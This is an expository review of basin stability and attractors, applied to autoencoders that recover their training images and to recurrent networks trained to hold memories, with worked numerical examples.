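# Basin stability in neural networks and their training: research from 2020 to 2024

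## Attractors, basins and the measure called basin stability

Basin stability is the probability that a system returns to its usual state after a random disturbance. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues proposed the measure in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (2013), with rainforests, power grids and the brain in mind. Such systems can settle into more than one lasting state, and some of these states are much less desirable than others. The same is true of artificial neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. Mostly between 2020 and 2024, several research groups looked for basins in trained networks and in training itself. This matters in practice because a disturbance to a network that steers a machine or answers questions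 may wear off, or it may affect the network from then on.

### States, attractors and basins

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that determines how the state changes over time. The rule can work in discrete steps, as an iterated map, or continuously, as a differential equation. The state is a list of numbers, and the set of all possible states is the state space. When a network is running, its weights are fixed and the state is the current activity of its units. If the network controls a physical device, the state also includes the device's positions and speeds. Training moves through a different space, called weight space, in which each point is a complete setting of the weights.

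A fixed point is a state that the rule maps to itself, but a system at a fixed point may not stay there if it is disturbed. Menck and colleagues illustrate this with a marble on a hilly track sunk in honey. The marble can rest on a crest or at the bottom of a dip, so both are fixed points. The slightest nudge sends it off the crest for good, but after a small nudge in the dip it creeps back to the bottom. The bottom of the dip is an attractor, meaning that all sufficiently near starting points approach it over time. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle, or a larger set of states on which the motion never repeats. The basin of attraction is the full set of starting points that end at a given attractor, here the stretch of track between two crests.

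*Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths, 2015) uses a map simple enough to work by hand, in which the next value of x is ax + x², with a between 0 and 1. When a is 0.5, the fixed points are 0 and 0.5. Starting from 0.4, x falls to 0.36, 0.31, 0.25 and on towards 0, while from 0.6 it rises to 0.66, 0.77, 0.97, 1.42 and on towards infinity. The basin of 0 is the interval from −1 to 0.5, with the other fixed point as its upper end.

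Local stability concerns vanishingly small deviations from a fixed point. Near zero the x² term is negligible, so each step roughly halves a deviation, and the fixed point is locally stable. At 0.5 the slope of the map is 1.5, so each step enlarges a small deviation by about half, and the fixed point repels nearby points. With many variables the slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian J, whose entries give the effect of each variable's present value on each variable's next value. A small deviation d becomes roughly Jd after one step and Jᵗd after t steps. The powers Jᵗ shrink to zero exactly when all eigenvalues of J (the factors by which J scales vectors in certain directions) have absolute value below 1, which is the eigenvalue test for an iterated map. A single eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value makes the fixed point unstable, and if the largest absolute value is exactly 1, the test is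 inconclusive.

For differential equations, the condition is that every eigenvalue has a negative real part. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) uses the largest real part, λ, to define a characteristic return time, −1/λ, over which a small deviation eventually shrinks by a factor of at least e, about 2.7. The deviation can grow first, in maps as well. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, but it sends the deviation (0, 1) to (10, 0.5) in one step, and the deviation takes eight steps to fall below its original size. If the edge of the basin is nearby, such growth can carry the system out of the basin.

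### Counting returns

Real disturbances have a size, so Menck and colleagues turned from the neighbourhood of the attractor to the basin as a whole. Let B be the basin and let Q be a region of state space, of finite volume, that holds the disturbed states one cares about. Then

S_B = Vol(B∩Q) / Vol(Q),

the share of Q that lies in the basin. Earlier work had treated the volume of a basin as the likelihood that a system arrives at a state in the first place. Menck and colleagues treated it as the likelihood of coming back.

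Computing such a volume directly takes a great deal of computation once a system has hundreds of variables. Their estimator instead draws T starting points at random from Q, runs the system from each, counts the M runs that end at the attractor, and takes M/T. Each run independently reaches the attractor with probability S_B, so the estimate has a standard error of sqrt(S_B(1−S_B)/T). The error is largest when S_B is 0.5, and at T = 500 it stays under 0.023. It does not depend on the number of variables, so a network with a million units needs no more runs than a pendulum for the same precision, though each run may take far more computation.

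The formula is less reliable when basin stability is close to 0 or 1. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016) point out in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* that detecting a small basin requires a sample on the order of 1/S_B. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If all 500 runs return to the attractor, the estimated error is zero, but this would happen about one time in twenty even with a true failure rate of 0.6 percent.

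Menck and colleagues measured basin stability in networks of 100 coupled chaotic oscillators, with 300 variables in all, where the desired state is all oscillators moving in step. According to the older linear theory, networks synchronise more easily as their wiring becomes more random, but their basin stability fell exponentially. A local measure (linear stability) and a global one (basin stability) can therefore rank the same networks in opposite orders.

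### The forest and the savanna

Their simplest example has one variable, C, the share of an area covered by forest, which ranges from 0 to 1. Above a critical cover, C_crit, the trees draw up enough water to sustain rainfall, and C changes at the rate r(1−C)C − xC, where r is the growth rate and x the death rate. Below C_crit, trees die without regrowing, and C changes at the rate −xC. With r = 1 and x = 0.2, growth and death balance at C = 1 − x/r = 0.8, the forest state. The other attractor is bare savanna, at C = 0.

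Any initial cover above C_crit leads to the forest, and any initial cover below it leads to the savanna. With Q = [0,1], the forest's basin stability is therefore 1 − C_crit, which falls in a drier climate because C_crit rises.

| Critical cover | Basin stability of the forest | Distance from 0.8 to the basin's edge | Local coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
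| 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.8 |

The local coefficient, the slope of the rate of change at the forest state, is x − r, which does not contain C_crit. If loggers cut the cover to 0.55, the forest grows back when the critical cover is 0.3 but dies when it is 0.6. An ecologist who timed the recovery from small losses would find the same speed in both climates, and would keep finding it until the forest state disappears.

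The bottom row also shows that basin stability can understate how vulnerable a state is to small disturbances. A fifth of all starting points still lead to forest, but losing forest on little more than 1% of the land is enough to make the rest disappear.

### What goes into the probability

The basin of the earlier map with a = 0.5 runs from −1 to 0.5. Its basin stability is 1 if Q is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, 0.75 if Q runs from −1 to 1, and 0.375 if Q runs from −2 to 2, although the system is the same each time. Klinshov and colleagues object that the investigator has to fix the class of disturbances in advance. A basin stability quoted without its Q therefore means very little. Schultz and colleagues make the dependence explicit by replacing the uniform draw from Q with any probability distribution that encodes which disturbances are likely, but somebody still has to choose that distribution.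 Menck and colleagues repeated their oscillator study with a different Q and found no qualitative difference, an easy check that others could copy.

The formula also leaves out time, so a run that returns after a million steps counts the same as one that returns after ten. van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems*, show why this matters with a model of carbon moving between air, land and sea. While human removal of carbon from the land stays low, every start eventually reaches the state with vegetation, so basin stability is at its maximum. But some of those trajectories first pass slowly by a global desert state. They therefore count a return only if it also meets a constraint, such as a deadline. Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, drop the attractor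 from the definition and measure the share of starts from which the system never leaves a region that the investigator has declared acceptable.

The time a system takes to return also matters when disturbances repeat. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues, 2017) defines an independence time, after which a disturbed system has probably returned close to its attractor. If disturbances are at least that far apart, each can be treated as independent, with the same probability of pushing the system out of the basin. If they are closer together, the system may not have returned before the next one arrives, so the probability calculated for a single disturbance no longer applies.

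### Ragged edges and the uncertainty exponent

Basins of equal volume can differ greatly in how predictable they are. *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (Daza, Wagemakers and Sanjuán, 2022) compares a basin shaped like one disk with a basin made of N smaller disks of the same total area. Both have the same basin stability, but the second has a boundary √N times as long. With a hundred disks, the boundary near which a small error changes the outcome is ten times as long.

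If a measurement fixes the starting point only to within a distance ε, the outcome is uncertain for any start closer than ε to a basin's edge. The fraction of such starts, f(ε), depends on the shape of the edge. For a smooth edge, f is proportional to ε, so measuring ten times more finely leaves a tenth of the uncertain cases. For a fractal edge, which shows new detail at every magnification, f is proportional to ε^α with α below 1, so the same improvement leaves more than a tenth. This α is the uncertainty exponent, and it equals the dimension of the state space minus the dimension of the edge.

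To cut the uncertain fraction tenfold, one must shrink ε by a factor of 10^(1/α), which grows rapidly as α falls. The factor is 100 at α = 0.5. It rises to ten billion at α = 0.1, an example that *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) works through. For a pair of coupled model neurons, *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) reports a factor of 10^5.6, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.18. When α is zero, finer measurement does not reduce the uncertain fraction. This happens with riddled basins, where every neighbourhood of a point in the basin, however small, also contains starting points that lead elsewhere. Some trained networks come close to this case.

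Rounding errors can carry a simulated run across a ragged basin edge. In their 2016 study of the estimator, Schultz and colleagues tested whether this makes its results unreliable. They simulated a driven pendulum with fractal basin edges at different numerical precisions, and some individual starts switched attractor as the precision changed. The estimated basin stabilities, from 1,000 starts each, still mostly stayed within one standard error of the value computed at the highest precision. The errors in individual runs apparently cancelled out.

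The estimator broke down on a map with three intermingled basins, where any patch containing part of one basin also contains parts of the other two. The estimates moved by up to 50 percent, with no pattern. Schultz and colleagues advise repeating the whole estimate at lower precision and comparing the shift with the sampling error. This check is sensible for neural networks because they often run at low precision.

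### Volume and margin

The margin is the size of push below which the system reliably returns to the attractor. Klinshov and colleagues call it the stability threshold and define it as the distance from the attractor to the nearest point on the basin's edge. Volume is an average over many pushes, while the margin depends only on the smallest push that prevents return, and the two measures can give opposite results. In a pendulum that Klinshov and colleagues use to model a power generator, that smallest push is a backward one once the driving force exceeds about 0.15. Yet at every driving force they tried, basin stability was higher for backward pushes than for forward ones.

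The gap becomes very large when a system has many variables. Klinshov and colleagues consider random pushes of a fixed size q, slightly above the margin σ, and estimate that the share of pushes from which the system fails to return grows as (q − σ)^((N−1)/2), where N is the number of variables. With 101 variables the exponent is 50. Random sampling just above the margin will in practice never find a failure, but someone who knows the dangerous direction can cause one at will. A basin stability near 1 is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from an adversary.

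Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, examined where the volume of a basin lies. Their system is a ring of identical oscillators, each pulled towards the phase of its two neighbours, and its attractors are patterns in which the phases make a whole number of turns around the ring. For 83 oscillators, they pushed each pattern in a thousand random directions and recorded the distance at which the pushes first left the basin. Boxes of that size, one around every attractor, together hold at most 10⁻³⁴ of the state space. Almost all of each basin lies further out, in long thin arms that wind between those of other basins, so a growing push may leave a basin and later re-enter it.

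Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, has since proved that this picture holds for a ring with a slightly different coupling. His formulas also give four measures of a basin, none of which is enough to estimate the others. With 500 oscillators, the basin of the pattern with all phases equal fills about 6 percent of the state space. The largest ball around the attractor that fits inside the basin has a radius of about 2.2. A push in a random direction first leaves the basin at a distance of roughly 14, and a typical point of the basin lies about 41 from the attractor. Only the radius is calculated exactly; the other figures come from limits for very large rings.

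The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a state has a tiny basin but its pattern survives small kicks. Tchinda Djeudjo, O'Keeffe and Carletti (2026), in *Rare but stable*, study a model of oscillators that move around a ring while they synchronise. None of a million random starts reached any of the patterned states they were looking for, so the basin stability of these states is below about one in a million. Yet when the system starts in one of these states and gets a small random kick, it keeps the pattern. Most of these states are only neutrally stable, however, which means that in most directions nothing pulls the system back. It stays where the kick put it, with the pattern still recognisable.

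### Return and tolerance

That last case lies on the border between returning after a disturbance and tolerating it. A marble pushed in a bowl rolls back because its own dynamics undo the push. A book pushed ten centimetres across a table stays there, but it tolerates the push because it is just as readable in the new position. Both would pass a test that checks only whether things still work after a disturbance, so the difference is easy to miss.

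Repeated pushes show the difference between tolerance and recovery. Given time to settle, a marble in a bowl returns to the same place before each push. A book on a table stays where each push leaves it, so the displacements add up and it eventually reaches the edge. Tolerance can be adequate, and a wide table may be safer than a shallow bowl, but evidence that a system tolerates pushes is not evidence that it recovers from them.

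### Three things called a basin in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use the word "basin" in three ways. One is the ordinary sense, applied to the state space of a running network. A network that feeds its activity or output back in as its next input is an iterated map with fixed weights, so it can have attractors and basins. Without this feedback, a network computes its output only once for each input, so it has no trajectory and therefore no basins.

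Training is also a dynamical system, one that moves through weight space, so it too can have attractors and basins. In plain gradient descent, each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss (a measure of the network's error), ∇L is its slope and η is a small step size. At a point where the slope is zero, the eigenvalues used in the stability test are 1 − ηh, one for each curvature h of the loss surface. Training therefore returns to that point after a small push if every h lies between 0 and 2/η. With η = 0.1, every curvature must be positive and below 20. In practice, each step uses a random batch of examples, so training from the same starting weights may end in different places, and those weights belong to a given basin only with some probability.

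In its third use, "basin" means a low-loss region, a connected set of weight settings at which the loss is low. Researchers often probe such a region by measuring how far the loss rises along a straight line between two trained sets of weights, and they call this rise the loss barrier. A low-loss region is defined only by the shape of the loss surface, so it need not coincide with a basin of training, which also depends on the update rule. On a flat valley floor, the curvature is zero and the eigenvalue is exactly 1, so gradient descent leaves displaced weights where they are. In a narrow pit with curvature 50 and η = 0.1, the eigenvalue is −4, so gradient descent moves away from the bottom even if the loss there is the lowest anywhere.

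The activity of a running network and the weights during training can therefore return after a perturbation, because in both cases a rule keeps updating the perturbed state. Low loss alone does not provide such a rule.

This matters for networks in use, whose weights are normally frozen. The activity and the weights can be treated as one system, in which the activity follows the network's computation and each weight stays as it is. Every weight then contributes an eigenvalue of exactly 1 to the Jacobian, whatever the rest of the network does. If a hardware fault or a deliberate edit changes a weight, the change persists for as long as the network runs. The activity may still settle, but into the attractors of the altered network. The network's behaviour may also remain acceptable, and researchers use the term "safety basin" for this tolerance of changes to a language model's weights. Restoring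 the original weights requires something outside the running network, either further training or an operator who reloads a saved copy.

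## Autoencoders that recover their training images

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. Its output has the same format as its input, so one can feed the output back in repeatedly until it stops changing. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized neural networks implement associative memory*, did this with overparameterised autoencoders, which have far more weights than they need to fit their training images. Many damaged copies of training images turned back into the originals, although the networks had been trained only to reproduce undamaged images.

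An associative memory is a system that restores stored patterns from damaged copies. The classic example is the Hopfield network, which stores only binary patterns. Its designer constructs an energy function with a low point at each pattern, and the network moves toward lower energy from wherever it starts. The autoencoders store full images without anyone constructing an energy function for them.

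### The experiment in one dimension

Suppose each image is a single number and the training set consists of −1 and 1. The map f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³ reproduces both exactly. Applying it repeatedly, starting from 0.2, gives 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80, 0.94, 0.995 and 0.99997. Starting from −0.2 gives the same numbers with a minus sign, approaching −1.

The slope of the map is 1.5 − 1.5x². The map also has a fixed point at 0, where the slope is 1.5, so small deviations grow and 0 separates the two basins. At −1 and 1 the slope is zero, and an error e shrinks to about 1.5e² in one step, which is why the last steps above are so fast. In *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2019) call attractors superattractors when errors shrink faster than geometrically, as they do here. They trained a 14-layer network on 20 handwritten digits, and it turned arbitrary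 images into one of those digits in a single pass.

Iterating f does not always lead to the attractor nearest the starting point. Every starting point between 0 and about 1.73 leads to 1, but f(2) is exactly −1, so starting at 2 leads to the more distant training point. Iterates that start beyond about 2.24 diverge to infinity.

### Five hundred images

The main network had a depth of 10 and 1,024 units per layer. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler trained it on 500 images from ImageNet-64, a collection of photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, until the loss was at most 10⁻⁸. With a loss this small, each training image is very nearly a fixed point. They then computed the Jacobian at each image, and every eigenvalue was below 1 in absolute value, so all 500 images are attractors.

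This would be unlikely for an arbitrary map. A colour image of this size consists of 12,288 numbers, so the Jacobian has 12,288 eigenvalues, and all of them must be below 1 in absolute value for the image to pass the test for an attractor. As a rough intuition, Radhakrishnan and colleagues put the chance that a fixed point in d dimensions is an attractor at 1 in 2^d.

To measure recovery, they damaged the training images with random noise or with squares of varying colour and size, then ran the iteration. An image counted as recovered if the error between the end state and the original was below 10⁻⁷. The fraction recovered estimates basin stability averaged over the stored images, with the damaged copies as the region Q. They call the rate remarkably high and report that it was still significantly above chance with half of an image corrupted. But a random pick among 500 images is right only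 0.2 percent of the time, so a network could beat chance and still fail on most images.

Nearest-neighbour search, which returns the stored image closest to the input, pixel by pixel, is a more informative comparison. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Can Implement Associative Memory* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2019), the preprint of the same study, found that the two methods had similar recovery rates across different patterns of damage. The network recovers images from its weights alone, while the search needs a copy of every image.

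In two of the published examples, the iteration converged to a different training image with content similar to the original's, because the damage had moved the starting image out of the original's basin. This failure is hard to notice without the original, since the iteration still converges to a clean photograph, as it does in a correct recovery.

The basins of a network with 12,288 inputs can't be drawn, so the researchers also trained a network on six points in a plane. They started the iteration from 10,000 grid points and coloured each one according to the training point where it ended. Some starts end at a training point other than the closest one, as the start at 2 does in the one-dimensional map.

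### The search for unintended attractors

The eigenvalue test at the training images cannot rule out attractors elsewhere, like the spurious attractors known to occur in Hopfield networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues looked for them in the 500-image network by iterating it from 40,000 ImageNet-64 test images, 10,000 images of uniform noise and 10,000 of Gaussian noise. Every run ended at a training image.

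None of the 60,000 independent starts reached a spurious attractor, so with 95 percent confidence, such attractors capture less than about 0.005 percent of starts drawn from the same mixture. The bound for either kind of noise alone is weaker, about 0.03 percent. These bounds don't apply to other kinds of starts, and random noise covers very little of a high-dimensional space. If there are 12,288 dimensions, Gaussian noise with the variance they used, 4, places nearly all starts in a thin shell about 222 from the origin. A spurious attractor could have a sizeable basin elsewhere that none of these starts would reach. Random starts can miss states that exist, as a million of them missed the oscillator patterns.

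Smaller networks did have spurious attractors. The preprint describes networks with 11 hidden layers of 256 units, trained on 100 black-and-white pictures and then iterated from 1,000 test images and 1,000 noise images. The networks differed in their activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input, and in their training method. The methods included Adam and RMSprop, variants of gradient descent that adapt the step size for each weight.

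| Activation function | Training method | Training images that are attractors, of 100 | Other attractors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | Adam | 53 | 59 |
| SELU | Adam | 30 | 17 |
| SELU | Gradient descent with momentum and weight decay | 18 | 6 |
| SELU | RMSprop | 100 | 0 |
| x + sin(10x)/5 | Adam | 100 | 9 |
| cos x − x | Adam | 100 | 0 |

The network in the fifth row passes the eigenvalue test at every training image but still has at least nine unintended attractors. The 500-image network used cos x − x and Adam, the combination in the last row, so its success does not extend to autoencoders in general. The initial weights also mattered. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues drew them from a wider range for the SELU network, −0.1 to 0.1, only 13 images became attractors, and hardly any run reached a training image within 1,000 iterations. Most of these results come from a single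 random seed per setting, with a few spot checks on other seeds, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

### Why a perfect fit is not enough

The map h(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x³ also reproduces −1 and 1 exactly, so its training loss is zero, like that of f. But its slope at both points is 2, so both repel nearby inputs. A start at 0.9 falls to 0.81, 0.68, 0.49, 0.31 and on towards 0. This is the map's only attractor, and it is spurious because 0 was never in the training set. The identity map also fits both training points, but it leaves every input unchanged. Training loss alone therefore can't distinguish the three maps.

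Trained networks show the same difference. One network fitted all ten colour pictures it was trained on, but the largest eigenvalue was above 1 at three of them. Each of the 2,000 test and noise images ended at one of the other seven.

Having more weights than training pixel values does not guarantee that an autoencoder's training images become attractors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks of 512 units per layer on 100 handwritten digits, which contain 78,400 pixel values in total. The network with one hidden layer had roughly 800,000 weights, but none of the digits became attractors. The number of digits that did rose to 12 with 6 layers, 49 with 16 layers, and 99 with 31 layers.

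For a single training example x, they proved when training produces an attractor. Take a network with one hidden layer of k units, f(z) = W₁φ(W₂z), where φ is the activation function and x has length 1. Suppose the initial weights are aligned with x, so that W₁ = xuᵀ and W₂ = vxᵀ, and that all entries of u are equal, as are all entries of v. Gradient descent preserves this form. The output is then always a multiple of x, so the network reduces to a map on a line. If s is the component of the input along x, the next value of s is kuφ(vs), where u and v now stand for the common entries.

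A perfect fit requires kuφ(v) = 1. The slope at s = 1 is kuvφ′(v), and substituting the fit condition turns it into

vφ′(v)/φ(v).

All other eigenvalues are zero, so x is an attractor if this ratio is below 1 in absolute value. For any v with φ(v) ≠ 0, some u gives a perfect fit. So if the ratio exceeds 1 over some range of v for a given φ, there are infinitely many perfect fits for which x is unstable. The path of gradient descent determines which fit the network reaches, and the proof follows that path to a specific v.

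With φ(z) = e^(2z) and initial weights of zero, the slope is 0.6 for one hidden unit, 0.28 for two and 0.16 for three, so wider networks pull more strongly towards x. For one hidden unit, the map is approximately s → e^(0.6(s−1)), which has a second fixed point near 2.6, contrary to the preprint's claim that the map has no other fixed point in this example. The second point is repelling, so it is not a spurious attractor, but iterations that start beyond it diverge. The proof shows that iterations starting near x return to it, but not how far the basin extends.

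### A film stored as a cycle

The same method can store sequences. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to map each of 389 frames of the Disney film *Steamboat Willie* to the next frame rather than to itself, and the last frame back to the first. Starting from random noise, the network produced one of the frames to numerical precision after a few iterations and then produced the rest in order. The attractor in this case is a repeating cycle, which reservoir networks can also store.

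For a cycle of n frames, the eigenvalue test applies to n successive steps of the map. In the simplified setting of the proof, which uses a separate network for each step, the eigenvalue for the full cycle is the product of the slopes at the individual steps. A cycle can therefore be stable even if one step doubles small errors, provided another cuts them to a tenth. An image stored on its own has no other steps to offset such growth, which may explain why sequences need smaller networks. The one-hidden-layer network that stored none of the 100 digits individually stored all of them as a single sequence.

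Return has a weaker meaning here, however, because after a large disturbance the network can rejoin the cycle at a different frame. After a small one, the film continues in time.

### When the effect holds

Jiang and Pehlevan (2020), in *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, analysed sigmoid autoencoders in the limit of infinite width, where the result of training has an exact formula. With a single training example, the Jacobian stays close to its initial value under certain conditions. For a two-layer network, its initial norm is around 0.5 or less, so the example becomes an attractor almost automatically.

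With several training examples, whether they become attractors depends on how large the inputs are. For small inputs, the trained Jacobian of a two-layer network has an eigenvalue of 1, and attractors fail to form. This is because small inputs stay in the nearly linear part of the sigmoid, and a linear map that reproduces two images also reproduces their difference, so it neither shrinks nor enlarges a deviation in that direction. Larger inputs reach the flat parts of the sigmoid, the largest eigenvalue drops below 1, and the examples become attractors. Rescaling the training images can therefore determine whether a network of this kind recovers them. An earlier theorem by Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues established attractors for any number of examples in very wide two-layer networks, but it assumes a different activation function, a frozen first layer and hidden activities that do not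 overlap between examples.

Plain iteration can also underestimate how much training data a network holds. In *How Much Training Data Is Memorized in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, Abitbul and Dar (2024) tried to recover training images with many pixels missing in an unknown pattern. They alternated passes through the autoencoder with a separate calculation that estimates which pixels are missing. This recovered far more than earlier methods, even in settings that researchers had considered impractical. Because the recoveries depend partly on the separate calculation, they are not evidence of larger basins. They do matter for privacy, because a training image that plain iteration fails to recover may still be extractable.

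An ordinary reconstruction test would give little sign that an autoencoder has stored its training images as attractors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained one autoencoder on 2,000 handwritten digits. All 2,000 were attractors, and repeated passes turned unseen digits into them. But in a single pass, the network reproduced 58,000 unseen digits with an average error of 0.0135, as if it had learned to copy digits in general.

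More recent work suggests that attractors are common in autoencoders but need not be training examples. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) repeatedly decodes and re-encodes an autoencoder's compressed code, and treats memorised examples as only one type of attractor. The attractors change during training, and the paths that codes take towards them can be used to detect when inputs no longer resemble the training data. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) tracks such changes in an autoencoder trained on the Ising model, a grid of small magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. Early in training, iteration carries codes far from where they began. Fixed points correspond to inputs that the network reconstructs perfectly, and the flow around them shifts as training continues, so the basins of a half-trained autoencoder do not reliably predict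 those of the finished one.

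## Recurrent networks trained to hold a memory

A recurrent network is a dynamical system by design, whereas an autoencoder becomes one only when someone feeds its output back in. At every step, the recurrent network computes its next state from its present state and the current input, x ← f(x, u), where x is the activity of its units and u is the input. Information about an input can therefore stay in the activity after the input has ended. Neuroscientists use trained recurrent networks as models of working memory, the short-term store in which a person keeps a phone number before dialling it.

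Each constant input gives the network a different map, with its own fixed points and basins. The map with no input matters most for memory, because it governs activity during the delay between a signal and the response.

### A network with one unit

The smallest recurrent network has a single unit, whose state x follows the rule x ← tanh(wx). Here w is the weight of the unit's connection to itself, and tanh is an S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1. If w is between 0 and 1, the state approaches 0 from any starting value, so the network stores nothing. If w is above 1, the fixed point at 0 repels nearby states and an attractor appears on either side of it. The attractors lie near ±0.50 at w = 1.1 and near ±0.96 at w = 2. With w = 2, a state that starts at 0.1 moves through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 towards the upper attractor.

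All positive starts lead to the positive attractor and all negative starts to the negative one, so the sign of x stores one bit. Each attractor's basin has the same volume at both weights, half the line, but the kick needed to flip the bit is almost twice as large at w = 2 as at w = 1.1. The kick must carry x past 0, so it must exceed 0.96 at w = 2 and 0.50 at w = 1.1. The speed of return differs even more. The slope at the attractors, w(1 − x²), is about 0.17 at w = 2 and 0.82 at w = 1.1, so the network removes nine tenths of a small kick within two steps at w = 2 but needs twelve at w = 1.1.

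Fast return makes training harder. Gradient descent adjusts the weights by calculating how a small change in an earlier state would have changed a later output. At an attractor, each step multiplies that influence by the slope, so over ten steps it falls to 14 percent at w = 1.1 and to about 16 billionths at w = 2. In *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023) argue that any system with two point attractors can store a bit indefinitely, but that the signal it would learn from dies out as the delay grows.

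### Finding fixed points among a thousand units

With one unit, a sketch of the map shows all the fixed points. For larger networks, researchers often stop the input and let the network run until it settles. This finds the attractors that the network reaches during its task, but it misses repelling points. In the one-unit network, it would find ±0.96, but it would find 0 only if the run started there.

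Newton's method searches for solutions of f(x) = x directly. It replaces the map with a linear approximation around a guess, solves for the fixed point of that approximation, and uses the result as the next guess. It can find repelling points as well as attractors, though it may miss points far from its starting guesses. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each point show whether that point attracts, repels, or is a saddle, which attracts along some directions and repels along others. Saddles are worth finding because basin boundaries often pass through them.

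### Four ways to bridge a delay

Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks of 1,000 units each on a small addition task. In each trial, a network receives two noisy signals, each lasting 100 time steps and followed by a 50-step pause. Each signal encodes a handwritten 0 or 1 as two numbers, and the network must output the sum of the two digits at the end. Training penalised errors only during the pauses, when a weighted sum of the activity had to stay constant, and during the answer, so the activity was otherwise free to vary.

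Ghazizadeh and Ching stopped trials at the end of the first pause and let each network run without input for ten times the length of a trial to see how it kept the first digit. They also tested longer pauses and, in a separate experiment, added random noise to the first signal.

| Behaviour without further input | Networks | With longer pauses | With noise in the first signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at a fixed point that encodes the digit (direct) | 703 | Almost no error, even at five times the trained length | Near-complete breakdown after modest noise |
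| Drifts to a single fixed point, whatever the digit (indirect) | 534 | Works until the added time equals the trained pause, then fails gradually | Withstands noise with over ten times the signal's variance |
| Approaches a repeating cycle | 182 | Loses the memory | As robust as the indirect networks |
| Approaches a fixed point or a cycle, depending on the signal (mixed) | 105 | Loses the memory | Withstands sizeable noise |

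The direct networks extend the one-unit design. One used four attractors, with separate attractors for the stored digits and the answer. Many of its units operated on the flat parts of tanh, and the small slope there made the network return quickly to each attractor, as happens at w = 2 above.

An indirect network encodes the digit in the position of its activity on a slow manifold rather than in an attractor. The slow manifold is a surface along which activity drifts toward the single fixed point so slowly that it has barely moved when the pause ends. If the eigenvalue in a direction along this surface is −0.001, a deviation from the fixed point shrinks by only 5 percent in 50 units of time.

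Basin stability is misleading for a memory of this kind. The activity returns to the single attractor whatever the stimulus, so the attractor's basin stability is high for the states that occur in the task. But the memory of the digit lasts only until the activity reaches the attractor.

The noise results look surprising because basins are supposed to correct errors. Ghazizadeh and Ching followed individual trajectories and found that noise had pushed the activity of direct networks into the wrong basin, where the network then held the wrong digit as stably as it would have held the right one. The indirect networks had no competing attractors to capture a stray trajectory, and the noise probably could not easily push activity off the slow manifold.

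The effects of noise in a signal can add up, unlike those of a single kick. Suppose the one-unit network with w = 2 rests at 0.96 and receives an input of −0.6, so that x ← tanh(2x − 0.6). After one step x has dropped only to 0.87, and it recovers if the input stops there. If the input continues, x becomes negative at the twelfth step and the bit flips. Ghazizadeh and Ching corrupted the signal while the network was still storing it, so the direct networks' failure does not show that a kick during the pause would make them lose a digit. Ghazizadeh and Ching accept that basins can correct small disturbances at the start of a memory period.

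The counts in the table depend on the training setup. Networks that started with strong random feedback connections tended to become direct, and those that started with weak ones became indirect or cyclic. The indirect type appeared only when the penalty applied to selected parts of the trial. When the penalty applied throughout, few networks trained well, and those that did were fragile under both tests.

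Slow transients also arise under more ordinary training. Ichikawa and Kaneko (2021), in *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, used standard gradient descent to train a network of 256 units to judge which of two successive signals had the higher frequency. The network was right more than 95 percent of the time when the frequencies, which were on a scale from 1 to 5, differed by more than 1. During the delay its activity oscillated, and the size of the oscillation encoded the first frequency. The oscillation then grew slowly towards a repeating cycle that was the same for every frequency, at which point the memory was lost. Reaching this cycle took about a dozen times as long as the trial up to the end of the delay. During training, the time to convergence lengthened as accuracy rose.

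Ichikawa and Kaneko attribute the network's robustness to a strong pull back onto the slow manifold. This pull undoes the part of a disturbance that moves the network's state off the manifold, but a disturbance that changes the size of the oscillation still changes the stored frequency.

### Counting the attractors that inputs can reach

A network may have many attractors that its inputs never lead it to. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues, 2021) defines an attractor as reachable if some input sequence leaves the network's state in the attractor's basin. The input then has the same role as a cue in the reservoir networks of the next section.

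Their measure, variability amongst attractors, is the number of different end states a network reaches divided by the number of states it starts from. The starting states are ones the network visits while it processes real input sequences. From each one, they run the network onwards with the input held constant. If three of four starts end at one attractor and the fourth ends at another, the result is 2/4, or 0.5. The formula counts the end states by giving each start a share of 1/k, where k is the number of starts, including itself, that end at the same place, and adding up the shares. Here the shares are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, which add up to 2. The measure ranges from 1/n, when all n starts end at the same place, to 1, when every start ends somewhere different.

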